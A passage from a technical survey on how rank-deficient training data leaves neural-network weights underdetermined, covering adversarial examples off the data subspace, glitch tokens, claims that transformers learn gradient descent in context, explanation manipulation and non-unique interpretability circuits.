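3. Multiplying by uᵢ divides each variance by m, so each null coordinate of the sum has variance k/(md).
4. With ℓ such coordinates, the squared length of the null part averages kℓ/(md). With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), it is at least half of that.

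The off-subspace gradient therefore has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

If half the units are active and ℓ = d/2, the bound is √(1/8), or about 0.35, and the typical length is 0.5. With d = 784, the bound fails with probability at most about 2 in 100 billion. It does not depend on the number of training examples, so a larger dataset from the same subspace would not reduce it.

Whether 0.35 is large depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. An input whose coordinates are each around 1 has length about √d, or 28 when d = 784. Outputs grow much more slowly with d, because the logistic loss is almost flat once an example has a confidently correct score. Melamed and colleagues estimate that, for the examples closest to the decision boundary, training effectively stops before the output exceeds about (log d)². If an output were 5 and the slope stayed at 0.5, moving the input a distance of 10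 would bring the output to zero.

However, the slope can change from 0.5 as the input moves, because units switch on and off. The label may therefore never change, even if the slope at x₀ is steep.

### One direction that flips labels

The second theorem addresses this with a specific direction. For an input with a positive output, the direction is the sum of the null components of all units with negative outgoing weights, minus the sum of those of all units with positive outgoing weights. For an input with a negative output, it is the opposite direction. Moving the input far enough in this direction changes its label.

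Here is a small case with inputs t(1, 2), where t is positive, and two hidden units:

ReLU(4x₁ + 3x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂).

Suppose a network has two units with incoming weights (4, 3) and (−1, 3) and output weights 1 and −1. On training inputs t(1, 2), its output is 10t − 5t = 5t. The incoming weights can be split into parts along and perpendicular to (1, 2), as (4, 3) = 2(1, 2) + (2, −1) and (−1, 3) = (1, 2) − (2, −1). Multiplying each perpendicular part by its unit's output weight, then negating the sum, gives −(2, −1) − (2, −1), which points along (−2, 1). Adding (−2, 1) to the input (1, 2) gives (−1, 3), where the units output 5 and 10 instead of 10 and 5, so the network's output changes from 5 to −5.

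But the recipe doesn't always work. If the second unit's weights are (3, 1) instead, the output on the training inputs is still 5t, but both units now have the same null component, (2, −1), so the two terms in the recipe cancel. No movement along the null direction can make the output at (1, 2) negative, because both pre-activations change by the same amount.

Such cancellation is unlikely when there are many more null dimensions than units, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When the input moves in the chosen direction, each unit's pre-activation changes by a multiple of the squared length of its own null component, plus cross terms from all the other units. The squared length is about ℓ/d, and the cross terms add up to about √(ℓm)/d. The first dominates when ℓ is much larger than m. Units that push towards the wrong label then receive larger inputs,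 and units that push towards the right one receive smaller inputs. The theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is a demanding condition. With 784 inputs, it allows at most three hidden units. A network with 100 hidden units would need more than 64,000 null dimensions. Melamed and colleagues describe the requirement that ℓ exceed m by this much as a limitation of their proof technique, so wider networks may well have such directions too, but the theorem does not cover them.

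When the condition holds, the label flips with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), and the length of the perturbation is at most

8√2 N(x₀)(m/k′)√(d/ℓ),

for a positive output N(x₀), where k′ is the number of active units with negative outgoing weights. For example, take 100 hidden units, 140,000 inputs and ℓ = 70,000, with k′ = 25. The bound is then 64 times the output. An input whose coordinates are around 1 has length 374, so if the output is 1, a change of at most 17% of the input's length flips the label. At an output of 6 the bound is already longer than the input. The bound becomes more useful as d grows, because √d grows faster than the outputs near the decision boundary.

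The direction depends on the network but not on the input, except that it reverses when the output is negative. An attacker who knew the weights could compute it once and use it on many inputs.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

Since the off-subspace slope comes from initial weights that training never corrected, it can be reduced by starting with smaller weights or shrinking them during training. If the incoming weights start with standard deviation β, the slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability as before. The standard choice, β = 1/√d, gives a slope of at most 0.71 when half the units are active and ℓ = d/2. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) lowers the bound to 1/√d for any k and ℓ, or 0.036 when d = 784.

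Weight decay shrinks the null components during training. With step size η and decay strength λ, T steps of training multiply the bound by (1 − ηλ)^T. For d = 784, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, about 3,700 steps give the same bound of 0.036.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks. They trained the networks on two datasets: random points from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. For each of 200 points, they then searched for a small perturbation that would change the predicted label. They limited some searches to the data subspace and others to directions perpendicular to it, and allowed any direction in the rest.

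Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor made the network harder to fool with both perpendicular and unrestricted perturbations. It had almost no effect on robustness to perturbations within the data subspace. The theory predicts this, because the data determine how the network responds to changes within the subspace, whatever the initial weights.

Projecting the MNIST images creates 752 exactly null dimensions, which gives a lower bound of 0.49 on the slope for a two-layer network with half its units active. The original images have only 65 blank pixels, which lowers the bound to 0.14. The theorems don't cover the many other directions in which the original images vary only slightly.

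They also trained every layer of a network on small datasets, such as seven points on a line in the plane, and drew the decision boundaries. Under ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the points, on either side of the line. Weight decay or smaller initial weights moved it farther away. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

### Curved data, deeper networks and Adam

The theorems assume that the data lie in a linear subspace, that the outgoing weights are fixed, and that training uses gradient descent or SGD. The linear subspace is the hardest assumption to drop. For example, points on a circle span the whole plane, so training can change every component of the weights, even though each point has a direction perpendicular to the circle. Melamed and colleagues leave open when a small perturbation perpendicular to a curved dataset changes the label.

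In deeper networks and those with a trained output layer, gradient descent still leaves the null components of the first layer's weights unchanged. But the later weights, which determine how much those components affect the output, are no longer fixed random signs. The five-layer experiment suggests, but does not prove, that the effect persists. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies another architecture, but with random weights, so it does not show what happens after training.

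The proof fails for Adam at an early step. Melamed and colleagues rotate the data so that the null directions become coordinate axes, which requires a rotation-equivariant optimiser, and Adam is not one. If the null directions are already coordinate axes, as with blank pixels, no rotation is needed and the bound on the slope still holds for Adam.

For null directions that mix several coordinates, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, offer a partial answer. They consider linear regression without noise and allow an attacker to move each input by up to a distance ε while the target stays the same. For any perfect predictor, half the worst squared error is then

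ε²‖w‖²/2.

The minimum-norm solution is therefore the most robust perfect predictor. With ε = 0.1, the running example gives:

| Weights | How training reaches them | Half the worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Gradient descent from zero | 0.025 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | Sign descent from zero | 0.028 |
| (3, 1) | Gradient descent from (2, −1) | 0.050 |

On inputs outside the training subspace, gradient descent can do better or worse than sign descent, depending on the starting point. Ma and colleagues analyze a case with three input coordinates and find that sign descent tends to end with larger weights.

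Ma and colleagues also trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. Accuracy on ordinary test images was similar, but the SGD models were consistently more robust to random noise and to adversarial perturbations. To find out why, they divided the noise into ten bands, from coarse patterns across the image to fine pixel-level ones. The coarsest noise hurt all the models about equally. Finer noise hurt the Adam and RMSProp models much more than the SGD models, especially in the middle bands on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

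In a separate test, removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images, starting with the highest-frequency or the weakest, had little effect on accuracy. The training task therefore barely constrains how a model uses those components. But real images vary at these frequencies, so the test is evidence about nearly degenerate directions, while the linear analysis assumes exactly degenerate ones.

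Image resolution also seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed to alter a label fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.00004 at 400. Neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution image are nearly redundant, so the null-space mechanism could contribute to the drop. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the classifier.

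Null directions cannot explain all adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold, the curved surface that natural images are thought to lie on or near. A model with no null component would still be vulnerable to these examples.

### Tokens that training rarely or never used

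An input can also leave the training subspace without an attacker. For example, the model that predicts 2, 5 and 8 for red, green and blue might be given a fourth colour, violet, which never occurs in training. Its prediction for violet is the intercept plus violet's weight. If that weight is zero, the five equivalent solutions in the earlier table predict 0, 5, 2, 8 and 3.75 for violet, although they agree exactly on the other three colours.

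In a language model, the equivalent of violet is a token that never occurs in the training text. When a user types it, the later layers receive an embedding unlike those they learned to process. Researchers call these *glitch tokens* because they can cause bizarre output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

*Fishing for Magikarp* finds undertrained tokens by combining tokenizer analysis, indicators computed from the model's weights, and test prompts. It found that these tokens are common across a wide range of models. The tokenizer affects how many there are. In the experiment with dummy tokens, *MUTANT* compared two tokenizers with similar vocabulary sizes, trained on the same text. The one that used multi-word tokens for the last 10% of its vocabulary produced far fewer undertrained tokens than the one that continued with pieces of words.

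Most glitch tokens are probably rare rather than absent. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes them as too rare in the model's training data to acquire a meaningful embedding. A token's frequency is the eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix along its coordinate, so a rare token corresponds to a nearly null direction.

The problem persists in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any test. By this standard, 17.2% of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of the 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B's are glitches. These figures are not counts of undertrained tokens, because a model may use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

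The repair changes the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most strings can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a glitch token can be replaced with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text. The simplest method is to delete the tokenizer rules that create glitch tokens, but this also changes how the tokenizer divides normal words. For instance, removing "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure". On Llama-3.1-8B, this method repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but 9.7% of the normal tokens stopped working, and the total number of glitches rose.

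Tang and colleagues instead search for the best replacement for each glitch token and substitute it only where that token appears. Across ten models, this repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average without breaking any normal ones. The substitution resembles projecting an input back onto the data subspace, but it also preserves the text's meaning.

Part of the improvement may come from the tests themselves, since shorter pieces are easier to spell and count. But the repair also lowered the model's prediction loss per byte by an average of 8.4% on ordinary text containing glitch tokens. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when given the same string as ordinary tokens, it correctly described an icon library.

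## What learned weights show about the algorithm a network has learned

Researchers often say that a trained network implements a particular algorithm, such as gradient descent. This claim can be about the network's weights, its outputs or its intermediate computations, and evidence about one of these may not support a claim about the others.

### Four claims about a pair of models

Two models can have the same weights, the same function on the support, the same function on every input, or the same intermediate steps, meaning that their hidden units take the same values on the inputs in question. Three small networks show that models can match in some of these ways but not others. Each network has two linear hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and is trained on the running example's inputs, t(1, 2).

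| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Hidden values at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ + 2h₂ | 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3x₁ − x₂ | x₂ | h₁ + 2h₂ | 1, 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | x₁ + x₂ | x₂ | h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2 | 5 | 1 |

Network B is network A with the null vector (2, −1) added to the first unit's weights. They have the same hidden values and the same output on every training input, but their outputs differ at (1, 0). Networks A and C both compute x₁ + 2x₂ on every input, but their hidden values differ even on the training inputs.

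When the input covariance is rank-deficient, two models that compute the same function on the support may have different weights and may disagree on other inputs. But a null component in the first layer does not change any hidden value on the training inputs, so it does not affect claims about intermediate steps on those inputs. The difference between A and C has another cause and would remain even if the inputs varied in every direction.

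The same four claims apply when the comparison is between a network and an algorithm.

### One layer and one gradient step

The claim about gradient descent rests on three kinds of result for a single layer of linear attention: a construction, an optimum and a proof of convergence. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed through the construction described earlier that suitable weights exist, but training might still find others.

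They therefore also trained a layer, on prompts of ten noiseless examples with ten input coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions and their sensitivity to the query agreed almost perfectly with those of the constructed layer. After a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged, the trained weights also matched the construction, and the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either one.

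The inputs in that experiment vary in every direction, so there is no null component in which a mismatch could go undetected. The layer's prediction is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and two polynomials that agree throughout an open region agree everywhere. Matching outputs in training are therefore strong evidence that this layer computes the same function on every prompt.

Ahn and colleagues proved that a preconditioned gradient step minimises the expected loss, but not that training reaches this solution. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient flow reaches it if the input covariance has full rank and the initial weights have a special form. The two matrix products must start at the same size, which can't be too large, and must be zero outside the blocks that the final solution uses. Zhang and colleagues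 leave other random starts to future work.

The phrase "gradient descent" suggests more about the procedure than these results establish. The layer predicts qᵀΓa, where q is the query, a is the average of the example inputs weighted by their labels, and Γ is the preconditioner. Any matrix Γ would make this a "preconditioned gradient step" in the formal sense, even −I, which steps uphill. We learn more from the value of Γ, which is close to the inverse of the input covariance after training on long prompts. With that value, the same formula could equally be called a Newton step with a stored curvature matrix, or least squares with the population covariance in place of the covariance computed from the prompt.

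If the inputs all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the training data do not determine all of Γ. For example, the earlier theorem on linear transformer blocks allows both Γ = diag(0.8, 0) and Γ = diag(0.8, 8) for the same task. A layer with either matrix takes a preconditioned gradient step, but the training data do not determine which preconditioner is right for inputs outside the subspace.

The intermediate steps match only under one interpretation of gradient descent. Suppose inputs have one coordinate, Γ is 0.4, and a prompt contains the examples x = 1 with label 3 and x = 2 with label 6. The query is x = 2.

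- A textbook gradient step averages the products of inputs and labels, (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5, and multiplies by 0.4 to get a weight of 3. It then applies this weight to the query and predicts 6.
- The attention layer scores the examples against the query, which gives 0.8 and 1.6. It then averages the labels multiplied by these scores, (2.4 + 9.6)/2 = 6.

The layer never computes the weight 3. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this mismatch by describing a gradient step as a change to the labels instead of the weights, and the attention layer changes each label in its input by exactly that amount.

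### Tests that separate gradient descent from least squares

Different algorithms can give the same predictions on ordinary prompts but not on unusual ones. Suppose a layer was trained on long prompts whose inputs have variance 1, so that Γ is about 1. If the inputs in a new prompt have variance 4, a is close to 4w, and the prediction is four times too large. Least squares would divide by the prompt's own variance and get the right answer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the trained layer tolerates changes in the tasks, and in the query if the prompt is long, but not this kind of change in the inputs. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix the problem for a single linear layer. Larger transformers with nonlinearities did better.

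Varying the prompt length also helps distinguish the trained layer from least squares. With noiseless labels, least squares is exact once a prompt has as many independent examples as input coordinates. The trained layer instead uses a fixed Γ fitted to its training prompts. If those prompts each had eight examples and a single input coordinate with variance 1, Γ is 0.8, and the prediction stays 20% too small however long the new prompt is.

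*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats similar failures as evidence against the whole idea of a learned algorithm. It cites experiments in which transformers trained on in-context least squares failed once the prompt distribution changed, and concludes that they were not running least squares and that their behaviour is consistent with memorisation. The first conclusion follows, but gradient descent with a fixed step size fails on such prompts too. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together as the inputs grew. Ruling out gradient descent would require prompts on which its predictions differ from the transformer's.

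### Deeper transformers

The match to gradient descent is looser in transformers with more layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers with several layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched these transformers to GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer model, the match required tuning ten parameters, and each tuned parameter makes the match weaker evidence that the transformer runs GD++. In this model, correcting the scale also no longer prevented the loss from rising when the trained and constructed weights were averaged.

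The theorems also become weaker as layers are added. Ahn and colleagues characterise an optimum for two layers only after setting most weights to zero and requiring the rest to form symmetric matrices. For more layers, they find critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, but these need not be minima. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure and gave a loss close to zero.

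Other researchers have proposed different algorithms, and *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists evidence for iterative Newton methods and ridge regression as well as preconditioned gradient descent. Outputs alone may not show which algorithm a network uses, as a one-coordinate problem illustrates. Suppose the average of x² in the prompt is 1 and the correct weight is 3. Gradient descent with step size 0.5 halves the remaining error at every update. The Newton iteration estimates the inverse of the average of x², which is also 1 here, and replaces its estimate z with 2z − z² at every update. If both methods start with a weight estimate of 1.5, they continue as follows.

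| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 2.8125 |
| 3 | 2.8125 | 2.988 |
| 7 | 2.988 | 3.000 |

Three Newton updates give exactly the same answer as seven gradient updates, on every prompt and in any number of dimensions. The two procedures therefore compute the same function, as networks A and C do, and differ only in their intermediate values.

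A network's depth might still distinguish between candidate algorithms, if each layer can carry out only one update. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) uses this argument for regression with a slope and an intercept. Gradient descent needed four steps to match the trained transformer, but the transformer seems too small to carry out four steps by the known construction. The paper therefore attributes the transformer's predictions to a closed-form solution, which calculates the answer directly. However, a small transformer might be able to take four steps in some other way. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) raises a more general concern. Earlier work shows that transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression and other methods, but it remains unclear whether training produces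 those algorithms.

Different training runs also don't always produce the same function. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises experiments in which adversarial attacks on transformers trained on linear regression transferred poorly between random seeds, and between transformers and classical algorithms. Models that agree on typical prompts can evidently respond differently to prompts designed to mislead one of them.

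### Pretrained language models

The models discussed so far were trained only on regression prompts. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that any weights produced by pretraining on ordinary text do so. Shen et al. argue that the constructions support only the first hypothesis, and offer three kinds of evidence against the second.

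Their first argument compares LLaMA's weights with those that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require. They calculate that the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This figure overstates the requirement, because attention scores depend only on the product of the two matrices. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse leaves every score unchanged but can make up to half of each matrix's entries non-zero. The other half must stay zero only because the construction stores labels in separate coordinates, which its scores ignore.

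The second argument comes from training checkpoints of the language model GPT-J. The model's ability to classify news articles from examples barely changed over a period in which its weights changed steadily. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning arises from a family of weight settings, so a proof for one setting is not enough. This fits the earlier results on non-unique weights and counts against any account that requires one exact set.

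The third argument compares functions, so it holds for any choice of weights. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model's predictions depend on the order. Shen and colleagues measured this dependence in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using ten orders of eight examples. The result rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent on the whole batch, but not approximate equivalence or equivalence with methods that process the examples one at a time. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities differently, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

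*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) brings the theory closer to real transformers by keeping the softmax. It gives weights for which the attention output approaches the direction of one gradient step on the population loss as the prompt grows. But these weights are again constructed rather than learned, and the result assumes an invertible input covariance. Overall, the question of which algorithm a network has learned is close to settled for one linear layer trained on regression with full-rank inputs. For deeper models, several descriptions fit. For pretrained language models, the claim that they perform exact gradient descent conflicts with the evidence on example order.

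### Reading Σw instead of w

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with much simpler models. They train linear decoders to predict a stimulus or a response from brain recordings, and then want to know which recording channels contain the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading this from the weights. They propose to read the *pattern* instead, which for a single output is

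Σw / (variance of the output).

Its entries are the covariances between each input and the output, divided by the output's variance. For the equivalent models (1, 2) and (3, 1), the output is 5t and has variance 25:

| | Model (1, 2) | Model (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Σw | (5, 10) | (5, 10) |
| Pattern | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |

The pattern is the same because Σw does not depend on the null component, as proved earlier. Multiplying the output, 5t, by the pattern recovers the input, (t, 2t).

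Haufe and colleagues addressed a different problem, which also occurs with full-rank inputs. Suppose one channel records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and another records only the noise, x₂ = n, where s and n are independent with variance 1. The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, with weights w = (1, −1). The second channel contains no signal but has a large weight because the decoder uses it to cancel the noise. Here Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the pattern Σw is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

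However, the pattern does not show which inputs the model uses. In the noise example, the pattern's entry for x₂ is zero, yet replacing x₂ with zero would change the output from s to s + n. In the running example, the model with weights (5, 0) ignores x₂, but its pattern is still (0.2, 0.4) because x₂ rises and falls with the output. The pattern also changes when the input distribution does, even if the model stays the same.

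Later work has restricted causal readings of both weights and patterns. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) find that only encoding models, which predict brain activity from the stimulus or response, support an unambiguous causal reading, and only in experiments where the researcher presents the stimulus. Converting a decoder's weights into a pattern turns it into a kind of encoding model, but the pattern still has no unambiguous causal reading if the researcher did not present the stimulus.

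### Changing an explanation but not the predictions

Explanation methods for neural networks often use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For a linear predictor, this gradient is w, so changing the null component of w changes the explanation. With the weights (1, 2) + 1,000(2, −1) = (2001, −998), the running example's model still outputs 5t on every training input, but its gradient makes the second input appear to lower the output sharply.

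Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) extend this to nonlinear classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. "Fairwashing" means making an unfair model look fair. They prove that if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, any classifier has a counterpart that behaves identically on the data but gives manipulated explanations. The surface may be curved, because the method only needs a direction at each point along which the data do not vary. In experiments, they retrained image classifiers to keep nearly the same outputs while changing the explanations to resemble an unrelated picture.

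As a remedy, they project each explanation onto the directions in which the data vary near that input. In the running example, this turns (2001, −998) back into (1, 2). For images, someone must first estimate those directions, and errors in the estimate can leave some of the manipulation in the explanation. The projection also removes accurate information. A model with weights (2001, −998) is extremely sensitive to small changes off the line, which an engineer worried about adversarial perturbations would want to know.

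### Equal functions with unrelated hidden values

Researchers also study a network by comparing its hidden values for different inputs. In *representational similarity analysis*, they compute the dot product of the hidden values for every pair of inputs, then compare these dot products between networks or with recordings from a brain. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows when such comparisons are informative for linear networks with one hidden layer.

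Networks with different weights can compute the same function on every input. For example, a two-layer linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs can have any invertible 2 × 2 matrix Q as its first layer, provided that its second layer is Q⁻¹.

| Rows of Q | Hidden values for (1, 0) | Hidden values for (0, 1) | Cosine similarity | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
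| (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 6 |
| (10, 10), (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0.995 | 203 |

The first network represents the two inputs as unrelated, and the last represents them as almost identical. In a larger network, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden values form the outline of an elephant without changing the outputs.

Requiring the smallest possible weights removes most of this freedom. In the example, each singular value σ of Q contributes σ² + 1/σ² to the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when σ is 1, so Q must be a rotation or reflection. These transformations can still change the individual hidden values, but they preserve dot products, so the two inputs have the same similarity, zero, in every minimum-norm network. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that all solutions with minimum total squared weight have the same list of similarities,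 which the training data determine.

Their formula for the complete set of solutions has a separate term for input directions that never occur in training. This term can be any matrix and doesn't affect the hidden values for the training inputs, so null components cannot explain the elephant. The elephant comes from the freedom in Q and from input directions that vary but are irrelevant to the task.

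A reliable comparison of hidden-layer similarities requires both networks to satisfy the same norm constraint, and that constraint must determine the similarities uniquely. Braun and colleagues also consider networks that minimise the size of the hidden values plus the size of the second layer's weights. These too have a unique list of similarities, but it generally differs from the list for minimum-weight networks, so comparing one type with the other gives an imperfect match even if both compute the same function. Minimising only the size of the product of the two layers, W₂W₁, leaves the hidden values nearly arbitrary.

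Each choice of norm corresponds to robustness to a different kind of noise. Noise in the weights makes hidden values comparable between networks, because it favours small hidden values and a small second layer. Noise in the inputs does not, because it favours only a small product W₂W₁. In the linear theory, good performance on new data does not make hidden values comparable either. If two networks have similar hidden values, the similarity may come from a shared pressure towards small or robust weights, as well as from the task.

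Braun and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from eight random initializations. Changing the null components of the first layer made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs but not to noise in the weights. Rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no outgoing connection made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights but not in the inputs.

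### Many circuits in one network

Even when every weight is fixed, a network can have more than one explanation. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network as a simpler algorithm that its parts carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one such explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways.

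1. **Starting from circuits.** They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and found 85. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a way that agreed with its activations. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.
2. **Starting from algorithms.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the activations in a group with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

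One reason for the large numbers is that a unit's activation can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

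When the input covariance has a null space, many weight settings compute the same function on the support of the data. Here there is a single weight setting with many possible descriptions, so projecting the weights onto the data subspace would not reduce the number of circuits. More varied inputs might rule out some descriptions, since a network with two binary inputs has only four basic input cases. But adding noise to the inputs during training did not consistently help, because it lowered the number of circuits and raised the number of interpretations.

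Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. An explanation may only need to predict what a network will do or help someone control it, and several explanations can do this. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. This argument is less convincing if the explanations disagree about a new input or an untried intervention.

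Another response to non-uniqueness is to add criteria that an explanation must meet. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and an extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues consider it more promising to require that an explanation account for every internal state and include a causal justification for leaving out any part of the network. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria. It is not known whether such requirements would restore uniqueness, or how far the results for tiny networks extend to language models.

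### Choosing a canonical representative

When non-uniqueness comes from a null space, a rule can select one weight setting from each equivalent set. For example, projection onto the data subspace maps (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) all to (1, 2). Minimising total weight similarly narrows the choice for consecutive linear layers, but only up to rotation. Re-centring the weights around layer normalisation removes another known redundancy.

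A canonical representative makes two models easier to compare, but it is a different model from the one training produced. For example, projection changes the output of a model with weights (3, 1) at the input (1, 0) from 3 to 1. The representative also depends on the rule used to choose it and, like the solution gradient descent reaches from zero, on the units of the inputs. Σw avoids the problem with units because its entries are covariances, which convert exactly from one unit to another.

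### Practical checks

To interpret a layer's weights, an analyst can start by reporting the spectrum of the activations that enter it. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so each unit's weights have one free dimension. If the analyst also states the threshold and the number of examples, readers can use the spectrum to see which weight changes have little effect on that layer's pre-activations. The spectrum does not show redundancies between layers, such as the difference between networks A and C.

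Projecting the weights then shows whether two models differ in their predictions on training inputs. Two linear predictors with the same projection are equivalent on the support. In a hidden layer, the comparison works only if the layer receives the same activations in both networks, since otherwise the same weights multiply different quantities. Two networks may also have the same units in a different order or at a different scale, and the analyst must correct for these differences before comparing the weights.

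Randomising the null component of the weights tests an interpretation of them. For example, if the weights are (1, 2) + s(2, −1) and s is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the predictions on training inputs never change, but the first weight is negative in 31% of draws and larger than the second in 37%. The training data therefore don't support a claim about the sign or ranking of these weights. The claim could still be true of a particular model, since one with weights (3, 1) does respond positively to its first input. If randomising does change the training predictions, the estimated null space is wrong, perhaps because the threshold was too loose or the sample too small.

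Comparing networks trained from different random seeds is useful when the null space is unknown. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and report that equally good networks can develop very different internal solutions. If a property varies between seeds, the task and training method together do not determine it. Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret because it can come from the training method rather than the data. In the running example, sign descent from zero always reaches (5/3, 5/3), although (1, 2) fits the data equally well. Agreement is more informative if it persists when the optimiser and the size of the initial weights also vary.

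Finally, the analyst can run the model on inputs outside the data subspace. Only this check measures what the trained model does there. For a linear predictor, one input per null dimension is enough to identify the weights, if the inputs are independent. For example, an output of 3 at (1, 0), together with the known projection, gives the weights (3, 1). A nonlinear network may behave differently at the next input, so a finite set of tests cannot determine its outputs everywhere. The tests also cannot show whether an output is correct, because the training data contain no labels outside the subspace.

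Networks A and C would give the same output in every such test. Telling them apart requires access to the hidden units. Raising the second hidden unit's value by 1 raises the output by 2 in network A and by 1 in network C.
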